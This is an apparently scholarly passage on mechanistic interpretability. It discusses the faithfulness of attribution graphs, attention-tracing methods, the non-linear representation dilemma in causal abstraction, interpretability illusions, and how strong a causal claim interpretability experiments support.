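The error terms also stay constant when an intervention should change them. Suppose an MLP's output is 10, with 7 from the features and 3 from the error term, and an upstream change halves the true output to 5. Even if the features' contribution also halves, to 3.5, the error term stays at 3, so the substitute outputs 6.5. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of graph, notes that the substitute matches the original model only on the given input.

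A transcoder with no error terms could still have the wrong causal structure. Suppose one MLP layer computes d = c, where c stands for Copenhagen and d for Denmark, and a later layer computes the answer y = d. A single cross-layer feature can read c and write both d and y. It reproduces the output of both layers on every prompt, but its graph has an arrow directly from c to y, whereas in the original model c affects y only through d. Inhibiting c lowers y in both the original model and the transcoder's replacement. To distinguish them, we can override d, which changes y only in the original model.

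Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this problem in a small network whose true circuit they knew, and found that common sparsity penalties can encourage such shortcuts. The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues can do so because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. One feature that writes perpendicular vectors of length 1 to two layers counts as √2, or about 1.4, whereas two features that each write one of these vectors count as 2 in total. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1.

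Evidence that a graph applies to the original model therefore has to come from perturbing that model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The graph's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. In a broader comparison, they made the same perturbation in the original model and the substitute. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. These results therefore support claims about nearby features better than claims about long chains.

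Some of this agreement is almost automatic. The weights on a direct edge come partly from the original network, so once attention is fixed, inhibiting A will nearly always affect B as the graph predicts. In a chain from A to B to C, the informative result is the effect on C. Because the researchers fix attention in these tests too, they can't detect effects that work by changing where a head attends. In Pearl's terms, the tests measure a direct effect that bypasses the attention patterns.

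*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines the faithfulness of an explanation relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance for error, which is a useful standard for attribution graphs. The tests give good support for predictions about the direction of an effect when researchers inhibit groups of features with attention fixed. They give much less support for predictions about the size of an effect or about other kinds of intervention.

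### Necessity and sufficiency of features

The tests usually show that a group of features affects the output, which is weaker than showing that the group is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the prediction, so they had to use negative multiples of its value. Features are never negative in normal operation, so these interventions put the model in a state that no prompt produces. They also chose the range of layers where each intervention had the largest effect. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, but if the prediction stays the same when a group of features is set to zero, the group is not necessary relative to that baseline.

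A test of sufficiency would keep only the features in a proposed explanation and check whether the model still behaved the same way. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't run this test on their simplified diagrams, which omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem". Simplifying in this way may leave out much of what produces the behaviour. With an earlier method for building circuits from features, the circuits small enough for its developers to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

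The method fails completely on some prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that it suppresses when it recognises a name. The researchers found these features only by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

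### Why a head looked where it did

Attribution graphs have a more systematic gap because they hold attention patterns fixed. They show what attention heads copy, but not why the heads read from one word and not another. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

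Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap in July 2025. A head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at two positions. If each is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ Σ a(i) b(j) fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ + remaining terms

Here a(i) and fᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, b(j) and gⱼ are those of a feature at the key position, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The remaining terms come from biases and reconstruction errors. If a term is large, its two features together raise the head's attention score between those positions.

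The researchers also need to know which attention heads carry each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and compute edges only between adjacent layers. But effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only very close to the original input.

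In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues selected 3–10% of the model's heads and altered the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in those heads' computation of where to attend. Haiku then stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that other heads otherwise compensate, as in the Hydra effect.

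The method can also reveal an unexpected algorithm. Kamath and colleagues found that when Haiku is asked whether a banana is a certain colour, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another set does so if they don't. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question. The earlier graphs had similar banana features as inputs in both cases, so they couldn't explain why the answers differed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Amplifying the output of a single head was also enough to reverse the answer, but only at an artificially high strength.

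This explains a head's score for one position, but how much the head attends to that position also depends on its scores for all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can examine those scores too, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

### Tracing routes without a substitute

Two methods from 2026 use the model's own heads and MLP layers, which avoids the problem of a substitute. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, which traces what made each head attend where it did. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Unpack, which divides credit for an answer among components and input tokens.

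| Method | What it decomposes | What it intervenes on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | The input to each feature | Features in the original model, as a separate check | Why heads attend where they do |
| ACC++ | Each head's attention scores | The inputs to one head at a time | What made an MLP layer write a signal |
| Unpack | The logit of the answer | Nothing | How the model would respond to a change |

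ACC++ splits each earlier component's output into signals along the directions to which a head's query-key matrix responds. It removes these signals from the head's input one at a time, starting with the most influential, and recalculates the attention after each removal until it falls below a threshold. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and two signals add 2 and 1 to the score of the first. The first position gets 95% of the head's attention with both signals, 73% without the stronger one and 50% without either. With a threshold of 80%, ACC++ selects only the stronger signal, but with a threshold of 60% it selects both.

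Removing the selected signals therefore disrupts the head's attention, so the signals as a set are necessary for that attention, relative to a baseline of zero. But the recalculation stops at that head, so it doesn't show that the signals are necessary for the model's answer. Franco and colleagues tested this separately by ablating signals on the Mary and John task, and report that the ablations often had a measurable effect.

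ACC++ also shows that the same head can do its job using different signals. For one name mover in the smallest GPT-2, the signals depend on whether the correct name comes first or second. If it comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that an automated labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". If it comes first, the signals are more general cues about sentence structure. A single circuit diagram for the task would not show this difference.

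Unpack makes no such removals, so its results depend on its rules for dividing credit. The version that splits credit equally between a head's query, key and value gave "Mary" the most credit on 97% of prompts, while versions that followed only the keys did so on at most 21%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to information missed by following only the keys. That seems right, but the equal split is still an assumption.

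Chen and colleagues state that Unpack describes what the model computed, not what it would compute if something were changed. The two can differ completely when the model self-repairs, because a decomposition still gives full credit to a component whose ablation has no effect.

They did check the scores that Unpack relies on against a separate set of interventions. In five Pythia models, they removed components' outputs from the inputs to all later attention layers or all later MLP layers, and measured how much worse the models predicted ordinary text. Among components in the same layer, the average rank correlation between the score and the drop in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. So the scores are a good guide to how much a component matters overall, but the experiment did not test the individual routes that Unpack reports.

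## Can several causal models fit the same network equally well?

Several causal models can fit the same network equally well, even when they disagree about how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined this in networks that had learned simple Boolean functions and were small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. The explanation was never unique. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms also aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm aligned with different parts of it.

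Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose an output unit is on whenever at least one of two hidden units is on. If "on" means true, the output unit computes OR. If "off" means true for the hidden units, it computes NAND, which is true unless both inputs are true. The two descriptions make the same predictions. A network may also copy a variable from one layer to the next, so that an algorithm aligns correctly with either layer. And when two heads back each other up, the two circuits that each include only one of them are both faithful. They are incomplete but don't conflict.

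Two algorithms really conflict when they reach the answer through different intermediate variables, as the two algorithms for hierarchical equality do, and both pass the test. The definition of abstraction allows this. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even one fixed network and one fixed simple model can have more than one alignment between them. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents a variable.

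### With a free choice of map, every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the most sweeping result of this kind. Distributed alignment search rotates a layer's activations before it matches coordinates to the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible function in place of the rotation. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then a correct causal model of every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

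1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers.

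The theorem covers interventions that use values from runs on actual inputs, as interchange interventions do.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. At each layer, the countably many inputs produce only countably many activation vectors. There are uncountably many real numbers, so we can give each of these vectors its own code number, separately in every new coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole activation. To read a variable V from its coordinate, we look up which input the code belongs to and compute the value the algorithm would give V on that input.

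Now we copy V's coordinate from a source run into a base run. V's coordinate then identifies the source while the spare coordinate still identifies the base, a combination that no input produces. Together, the two coordinates determine the algorithm's output after the swap. By the third assumption, uncountably many activations lead the network to that output. We choose one that we haven't used yet and define the map so that the swapped combination translates back into it. The rest of the network then produces the same output as the algorithm.

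Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality by comparing A₁ with A₂ and A₃ with A₄, but keeps all its inputs distinct. We want to show that it implements a rival algorithm, which compares A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄. On the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), A₁ and A₃ differ and A₂ and A₄ match, so the rival algorithm's answer is 0. If we replace the result of its first comparison with the result from (1, 0, 1, 0), where A₁ and A₃ match, its answer becomes 1. The constructed map looks up both inputs, computes this answer and selects an activation that makes the network output 1. The map therefore supplies the comparison of A₁ with A₃, which the network never makes.

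The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-built network for this task because the network violates the second assumption. Its hidden units don't preserve whether x₁ = x₃, so no function of them, however complicated, can recover it. Trained networks seldom discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations. The third assumption can fail because some language models may be unable to rank certain tokens first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

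### Random networks that pass the test

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using invertible neural networks with up to ten layers, and measured their interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs of inputs.

Linear maps reproduced the pattern Geiger, Wu and colleagues had reported on the hierarchical equality task, in which the equality variables were much harder to find in the third layer. With a nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. So the apparent finding that the network computes the two equalities early and then combines them depends on the kind of map used. The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, which can't do the task.

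IIA stayed around 50% with every map tested for the algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and computes everything else in one step. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues mention that even multi-layer invertible networks failed to learn the required maps, but this failure applies only to this algorithm. Further tests by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the first object can be recovered from the hidden units and that their map was too small to extract it.

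The researchers then studied a task in which the model must supply the indirect object of sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Their algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. They tested it on four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, but models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100% with random weights. The two smaller models scored lower when fully trained than with random weights.

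A network that can't do a task can score 100% IIA because nearly every test swaps activations between two different inputs. The swap creates a new combination of coordinates, and the map determines which activation that combination becomes. Swapping activations between an input and itself changes nothing, so that test would expose the network's wrong answers. Anyone who reports an IIA should therefore also report the network's accuracy without interventions, as Sutter and colleagues do.

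For the largest model, they also varied the map's complexity and tracked the results through training. The model starts to master the task around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA on the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout training, including at random initialisation |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Near-perfect for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
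| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

Simpler maps can succeed as the model learns more. This suggests that a complex map performs computation that the trained network later performs itself. The linear map's score also follows the model's own accuracy fairly closely, so it seems to be the more trustworthy measure. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. However, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

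The resulting problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma. With a simple map, researchers may miss variables the network encodes in a complicated way, while with a complex one they may find variables that aren't there. They had the same difficulty with probes, because a powerful probe can compute a property itself instead of reading it from the activations. They proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one.

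### What linear maps still let through

The most direct reply to the theorem is to permit only linear maps, such as rotations. A linear map can't act as a lookup table for arbitrary inputs, so the proof no longer works. Attention heads and MLP layers also read the residual stream linearly, which is another reason for the restriction.

But the restriction to linear maps assumes that networks represent causal variables linearly, which may be false. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store sequences in "onion" representations, where a vector's direction gives a symbol's identity and its size gives the symbol's position, so no linear map can separate identity from position. They also say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. This supports using linear maps, but less than it seems to, because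 most of the searches used linear methods and would have missed a nonlinear variable.

Linear maps can also give false positives. In 2024, Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described what they called an interpretability illusion. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, patching a subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the feature under study. A network with three hidden units is enough to show how:

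h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network computes y = 2h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ is zero on every input and h₃ equals x, the output is y = x. The output ignores h₁, which also equals x. Suppose we run the network on x = 1, which gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and patch from x = 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves y at 1. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes it. The difference between the two runs is (4, 0, 4), and its component along this direction is (2, 2, 0), so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and y = 4 + 1 = 5, the output for x = 5. The same patch works for any pair of inputs. The direction therefore gets perfect IIA as a representation of x, although the patch doesn't change h₃, which carries x to the output in the unpatched network.

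Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) They argued that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a patch and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. We can see the point about definitions by rewriting the example with p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The output is then

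y = √2p − √2q + h₃

In these coordinates, p is a cause of y. On ordinary inputs its contribution cancels with that of q, and the patch works because it changes p without changing q. The interventionist definition of a cause gives no reason to treat h₁ and h₂, rather than p and q, as the real variables.

They also argued, correctly, that an intervention isn't faulty merely because it changes something that has no effect on the output. Patching along the direction (1, 0, 1) also changes the inert unit h₁, but it gives (5, 0, 5) and works through h₃, the normal route. If we remove h₁ from both patches, the genuine one still works because it still changes h₃, but the illusory one does nothing because it is left with only h₂, which is zero in both runs. Inert directions are therefore not a problem in themselves, but that doesn't make p a good description of how this network gets x to its output.

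Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a related failure in which both directions are active on ordinary text. In their thought experiment, a language model correctly uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose this neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and another direction is −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural ones. The model uses "are" whenever the second value is positive. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" are both singular, so their values are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Patching from the woman sentence into the man sentence along the direction halfway between the gender and number directions gives (0, 0.5), so the model now continues with "are".

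The patch makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb's number, but it only connects a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that affects the output. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. This simple case would be easy to detect, because without a patch the model still outputs "is" after "The woman next to the counter", while the false rule predicts "are". A false causal model is harder to detect when it also predicts the unpatched outputs correctly, as in the three-unit network.

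Real models lack this artificial neuron, but they often have directions that separate inputs by a property irrelevant to the task. They can also have unexpected steering directions, such as one that adds a constant to the results of arithmetic problems. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search found parasite features in pretrained models on agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Allowing only linear maps blocks the proof that any causal model fits any network, but a high IIA can still support a false explanation.

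According to Geiger and colleagues, part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the system uses that information for the task. Parasite features such as the gender neuron fail the second requirement, because they carry the information but the model doesn't use it. An interchange intervention can miss this because the intervention can supply the missing connection.

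### When two inputs always agree

A false causal model can pass even without a change of coordinates. Take a network with inputs X₁ and X₂ in which

X₃ = X₁

X₄ = X₂

X₅ = X₃

X₁ determines the output, X₅, and X₂ is irrelevant. Suppose we test only inputs on which X₁ and X₂ are equal. The proposed explanation is the chain Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, where each variable copies the one before it. The alignment map matches Y₁ to X₂, Y₂ to X₃ and Y₃ to X₅, so the wrong input, X₂, is the cause in this explanation.

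| Input (X₁, X₂) | Intervention | Network's output X₅ | Prediction Y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | Set X₃ and Y₂ to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set X₃ and Y₂ to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | None | 1 | 0 |

The false model passes every test on equal inputs, including the interventions on the intermediate variable. It fails only on the last row, which the test set doesn't include.

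Something similar can easily happen with language models. If every prompt in an experiment has the names in the order "Mary, John, John", the right answer is always both the first name and the only name that occurs once. A variable for the name's position and a variable for whether it is repeated would then agree on every prompt.

One could object that the false model is fine as long as it is stated with the condition X₁ = X₂. Networks do learn shortcuts that work on nearly all the inputs they receive and fail on unusual ones, and we want to explain those shortcuts. If we rejected every explanation that has exceptions, we would have almost none left. Testing can't rule out exceptions either. For any explanation and any finite set of test inputs, we could build a second network that behaves identically on all of them and differently on one more, so we have to assume something about untested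 inputs.

I think this objection justifies limited explanations, but not this one. With the condition attached, the model predicts correctly. But even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), no path leads from X₂ to X₅, so the claim that X₂ produces the output is still wrong. The condition specifies when we can safely use the model for predictions, not whether the model describes the mechanism.

### A rock that runs every program

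Philosophers of mind had a similar dispute in the 1980s and 1990s, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple definitions of computation are trivial. Under one such definition, a physical system implements a program whenever we can match the system's successive states to the program's. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different physical states. If we match the first to a program's first state, the second to its second, and so on, the rock implements that program, and if we match them to a different program's states, it implements that one instead.

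David Chalmers answered that the program's state usually has several components and that each must correspond to its own part of the system. These parts must also be causally related in the right way, so that if one component had been different, the system would still have followed the program. The labelled rock fails this test because its labels cover only the sequence of states that actually happened.

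Causal abstraction seems to meet Chalmers's demands, since it assigns separate variables and tests what happens when they change. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. The theorem shows that causal and counterfactual conditions aren't enough when we can choose the parts freely. A new coordinate is a "part" of the network only in the sense that we can compute it from the activations.

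They accept the theorem and separate implementation from explanation. On their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the interventions match, however contrived the map is. They argue that such a map meets every requirement of an interventionist account of causation. For every "what if" question about the algorithm, the map specifies a change to the network that has the predicted effect, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others.

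This position is coherent, but the control it offers requires no knowledge of how the network works. To use the map from the proof, we would have to look up the base and the source, compute the algorithm's answer ourselves, and then write in an activation that produces it. Anyone who can overwrite a network's activations can make it give any answer this way.

Geiger and colleagues agree that an implementation of this kind may explain very little. We almost always want to understand a network beyond one fixed set of behaviours, and to know what it will do on untried inputs, after further training, and on tasks whose boundaries are vague. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgements. We would expect her to succeed with arrows that point up or down. If she failed,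 we would conclude that her internal state represented at most sameness of faces, not sameness in general.

By this standard, a good explanation uses variables that are part of how the system works, because new inputs will then set them to the right values. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how well a model would do on altered versions of a task. An altered version of the price-bracket task, for instance, might give the price in Turkish lira.

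Testing whether the maps generalise does reveal the problem with those in the random networks. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on indirect-object sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, the IIA was low. Testing generalisation also resolves the puzzle of the equal inputs, once the tests include (1, 0).

But it is unclear how far an explanation has to generalise. The nonlinear maps did generalise to new pairs of sentences when the names were familiar, so a researcher who tested only that would have accepted an explanation of a random network. A wider test will not always help either. The directions for gender and number in a language model probably work for many nouns and sentences, so a parasite feature that combines them might transfer to new text as well as a genuine one. Generalisation is good evidence against a memorised map, but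 weaker evidence that the network normally uses the variable.

### Disturbing what the explanation leaves out

Another approach is to make the test harder to pass. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems whose correct high-level explanations are known. The systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, a 1970s microprocessor and a small transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, the researchers also constructed false explanations and checked whether the metrics distinguished them from the true ones.

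Metrics that compare only outputs, or only the information in the internal states, did not do this reliably. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best, but one of them, IIA, detected the subtle flaw in only two of six controlled tests. One reason is that IIA measures only the final output, so an explanation can get a perfect score while being wrong about the variables in between.

Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the causal abstraction error (CAE), which they compute as follows:

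1. Choose one or more variables of the simple model at random and set them to random values.
2. Set the matching parts of the low-level system to a state that corresponds to those values.
3. In some of the trials, also overwrite the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant with random values.
4. Run both models and measure how far apart they are on the variables of interest.
5. Average over many trials.

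CAE detected all six flaws. It missed two of them without step 3, which disturbs the parts that the explanation leaves out, so much of its advantage comes from that step.

The same step would expose some of the false models described above. In the puzzle of the equal inputs, X₁ is irrelevant according to the explanation, and X₃ and X₅ should depend only on X₂, but overwriting X₁ changes them both. In the three-unit network, the claim that p alone carries x to the output fails when we disturb h₃. The ordinary test did not reveal these errors because its inputs never put the network in the states that the two disturbances produce.

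The step is harder to apply to a language model. A correct explanation of subject-verb agreement might involve a single direction in one layer, but the other directions carry everything else the model needs to produce a sensible verb. If we overwrite them all with noise, the model will fail even though the explanation is right. Replacing them with their values from other suitable sentences, as in causal scrubbing, would disrupt the model less. Even in the simulations, disturbing the excluded parts made the valid explanation look worse and the flaw harder to detect in one of the six tests.

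Rare errors also take many interventions to find. CAE needed at most about 30 interventions to expose a false explanation in most of the systems, but Méloux and colleagues show that the number needed is inversely proportional to how often the explanation fails. If it fails on one random intervention in 100, we need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

CAE also takes the alignment map as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated enough map can still pass, so their metric doesn't resolve the non-linear representation dilemma. They built all the maps in their benchmark by hand, from systems they already understood, so the benchmark doesn't show how well CAE would judge a map learned through training, which is what researchers usually have when they study a language model.

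## How strong a causal claim does an experiment support?

An experiment on a network can show that an activation and an answer tend to occur together, that changing the activation changes the answer on average, or that a different activation on one specific run would have led to a different answer. Pearl calls these three levels association, intervention and counterfactual. Each level normally requires more evidence than the one before, and papers often describe a result in terms that belong to a higher level.

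### Three levels for one prompt

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we want to know what effect layer 5 has on that answer. Let x be the prompt, h the activation of layer 5, and y the answer.

- Association: how often is the answer "Paris" on prompts where layer 5 has this activation? This is P(y | h).
- Intervention: how often would the answer be "Paris", over a set of prompts, if we overrode layer 5's activation with h′? This is P(y | do(h = h′)), where "do" marks the override.
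- Counterfactual: the model has just answered "Paris". What would it have answered on this same run if layer 5 had taken the value it has on "The Colosseum is in"? This is y(x, h ← h′).

Joshi and colleagues place the common methods on these levels. Applied to layer 5, their classification looks like this:

| Method | Level | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
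| Probing | Association | A classifier can read the city from layer 5. | Whether the model uses it |
| Ablation | Intervention | Removing layer 5's output makes "Paris" less likely on the tested prompts. | Whether another layer could do the same job |
| Activation patching | Intervention | Copying in layer 5's activation changes the answer on the tested prompts. | Whether layer 5 is the only place where this works |
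| Steering (adding a multiple of some direction to h) | Intervention | The direction controls the answer over the tested range. | Whether the direction is the model's own variable for the city |

Evidence from one level rarely settles a question at the next. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that in almost all structural causal models, observations alone don't determine what interventions would do.

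Average results of interventions can fail to determine counterfactuals about individual prompts in the same way. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 prompts correctly with layer 5 intact and 50 with layer 5 ablated, so the average effect of the ablation is zero. If it got the same 50 right both times, layer 5 made no difference to whether any answer was correct. If it got the other 50 right after the ablation, layer 5 made a difference to whether the answer was correct on all 100 prompts.

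### Which counterfactuals can we compute?

Researchers disagree about whether patching and ablation can establish necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda treat noising as a test of it, and Barez and colleagues define a necessary component as one whose removal makes the behaviour disappear. Joshi and colleagues object that patching only identifies a sufficient way to control the output. Necessity, they argue, is a counterfactual about a specific input,

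y(x, h ← 0) ≠ y(x)

and therefore takes more than an intervention. Pearl's recipe for a counterfactual has three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the background conditions of this particular case.
2. Action: override the variable.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome with those background conditions unchanged.

For a patient, abduction is the hard part, because recovery depends on many things that nobody measured. In a network with fixed weights, however, the input and the intervention determine the result, as Asiaee notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026). The researcher already knows the input, so abduction has nothing to infer, and the network itself computes the prediction. For such a network, it is therefore hard to accept Joshi and colleagues' claim that patching performs only the action because it lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction require.

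One extra run is therefore enough to check the inequality above. In the example with 100 prompts, a researcher can tell which of the two cases holds by comparing the two runs on each prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda are right that noising tests necessity, as long as the claim names the prompt and the baseline.

Part of the disagreement is about what "sufficient" and "necessary" mean. Joshi and colleagues call a patch sufficient if it changes the average output, which successful noising and successful denoising both do. Heimersheim and Nanda call it sufficient if it restores the behaviour. "Necessary" also has a stronger meaning in the rules that Joshi and colleagues used to classify papers, where the sample evidence for necessity is that no alternative achieves the same behaviour, which a single ablation can't show. Joshi and colleagues are therefore right to warn against calling a patched component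 "the mechanism", and they too recommend testing in both directions.

Abduction matters when the model samples its answer. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 70%, and the sampler outputs "Paris" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.7. The model answered "Paris", so the number was below 0.7. Now suppose an intervention lowers the probability to 35%. With the same random number, the model would still have answered "Paris" if the number was below 0.35, and the chance of that is 0.35/0.7, or 50%. A run with a new random number would give "Paris" 35% of the time. A researcher who saved the original random number can reuse it.

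A counterfactual about a high-level variable, such as "What would the model have said if it had believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome?", doesn't specify an activation. One researcher might copy layer 5 from the Colosseum prompt, which changes the landmark along with the city. Another might add a "Rome" direction, and a third might edit the weights. Each can compute the effect of her change, but the three answers may differ, and the network doesn't determine which change matches the belief. An alignment map would specify the matching change, but several maps may fit equally well. Counterfactuals about training ("what if the model had never read about Paris?") are well defined, but computing them requires retraining the model.

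### What an experiment measures and what its description claims

In causal inference, an estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question. Evidence identifies an estimand if, together with stated assumptions, it leaves only one possible value. Joshi and colleagues compare the estimand an experiment identifies with the one its description requires. The two can differ because the evidence comes from too low a level, or because several explanations at the right level fit the evidence equally well.

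Probing gives a clear example of evidence from too low a level. A linear probe can predict a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. This measures how well a classifier can recover the part of speech, but the claim that BERT represents parts of speech requires evidence about the effect of removing that information. According to Joshi and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such probes use and found that BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

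Even an intervention can show that a place in the network matters without showing which variable there matters. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a test for this in a study of how models explain their answers to multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question contains a cue that points to one option, and we want to know whether the model's explanation draws on that cue. A probe may find the cue in the activations even if the explanation doesn't depend on it. Overwriting those activations may garble the explanation only because the model needs them to write fluently. The proposed test replaces the representation of the cue with that of a different cue. The explanation must then shift towards the new cue more than it does after a matched intervention that carries no information about which cue was used.

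The same control would help with layer 5. Copying in its Colosseum activation shows that the layer carries information about the landmark only if this moves the answer towards "Rome" by more than a similar change unrelated to landmarks does.

### Two audits of causal language

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often papers claim more than their methods support. For 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, they separately rated the causal level of the claim's wording and of the method behind it. "Correlates with" counts as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual.

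Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% were worded at a higher level than their method supports (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was usually one level, as when a paper presents a patching result as "the circuit". In 12.4% of claims it was two levels, as when a paper describes a probing result as "the model encodes". Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the pattern.

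These figures depend heavily on how the claims were classified. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims with human oversight, and seven language models then classified them again from a fixed prompt. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the seven, and with Opus 4.5 it was only 42% this time. The models' agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, just below the researchers' target of 0.6. When the researchers excused 12 claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase, the share with a gap fell from 53.5% to 47%.

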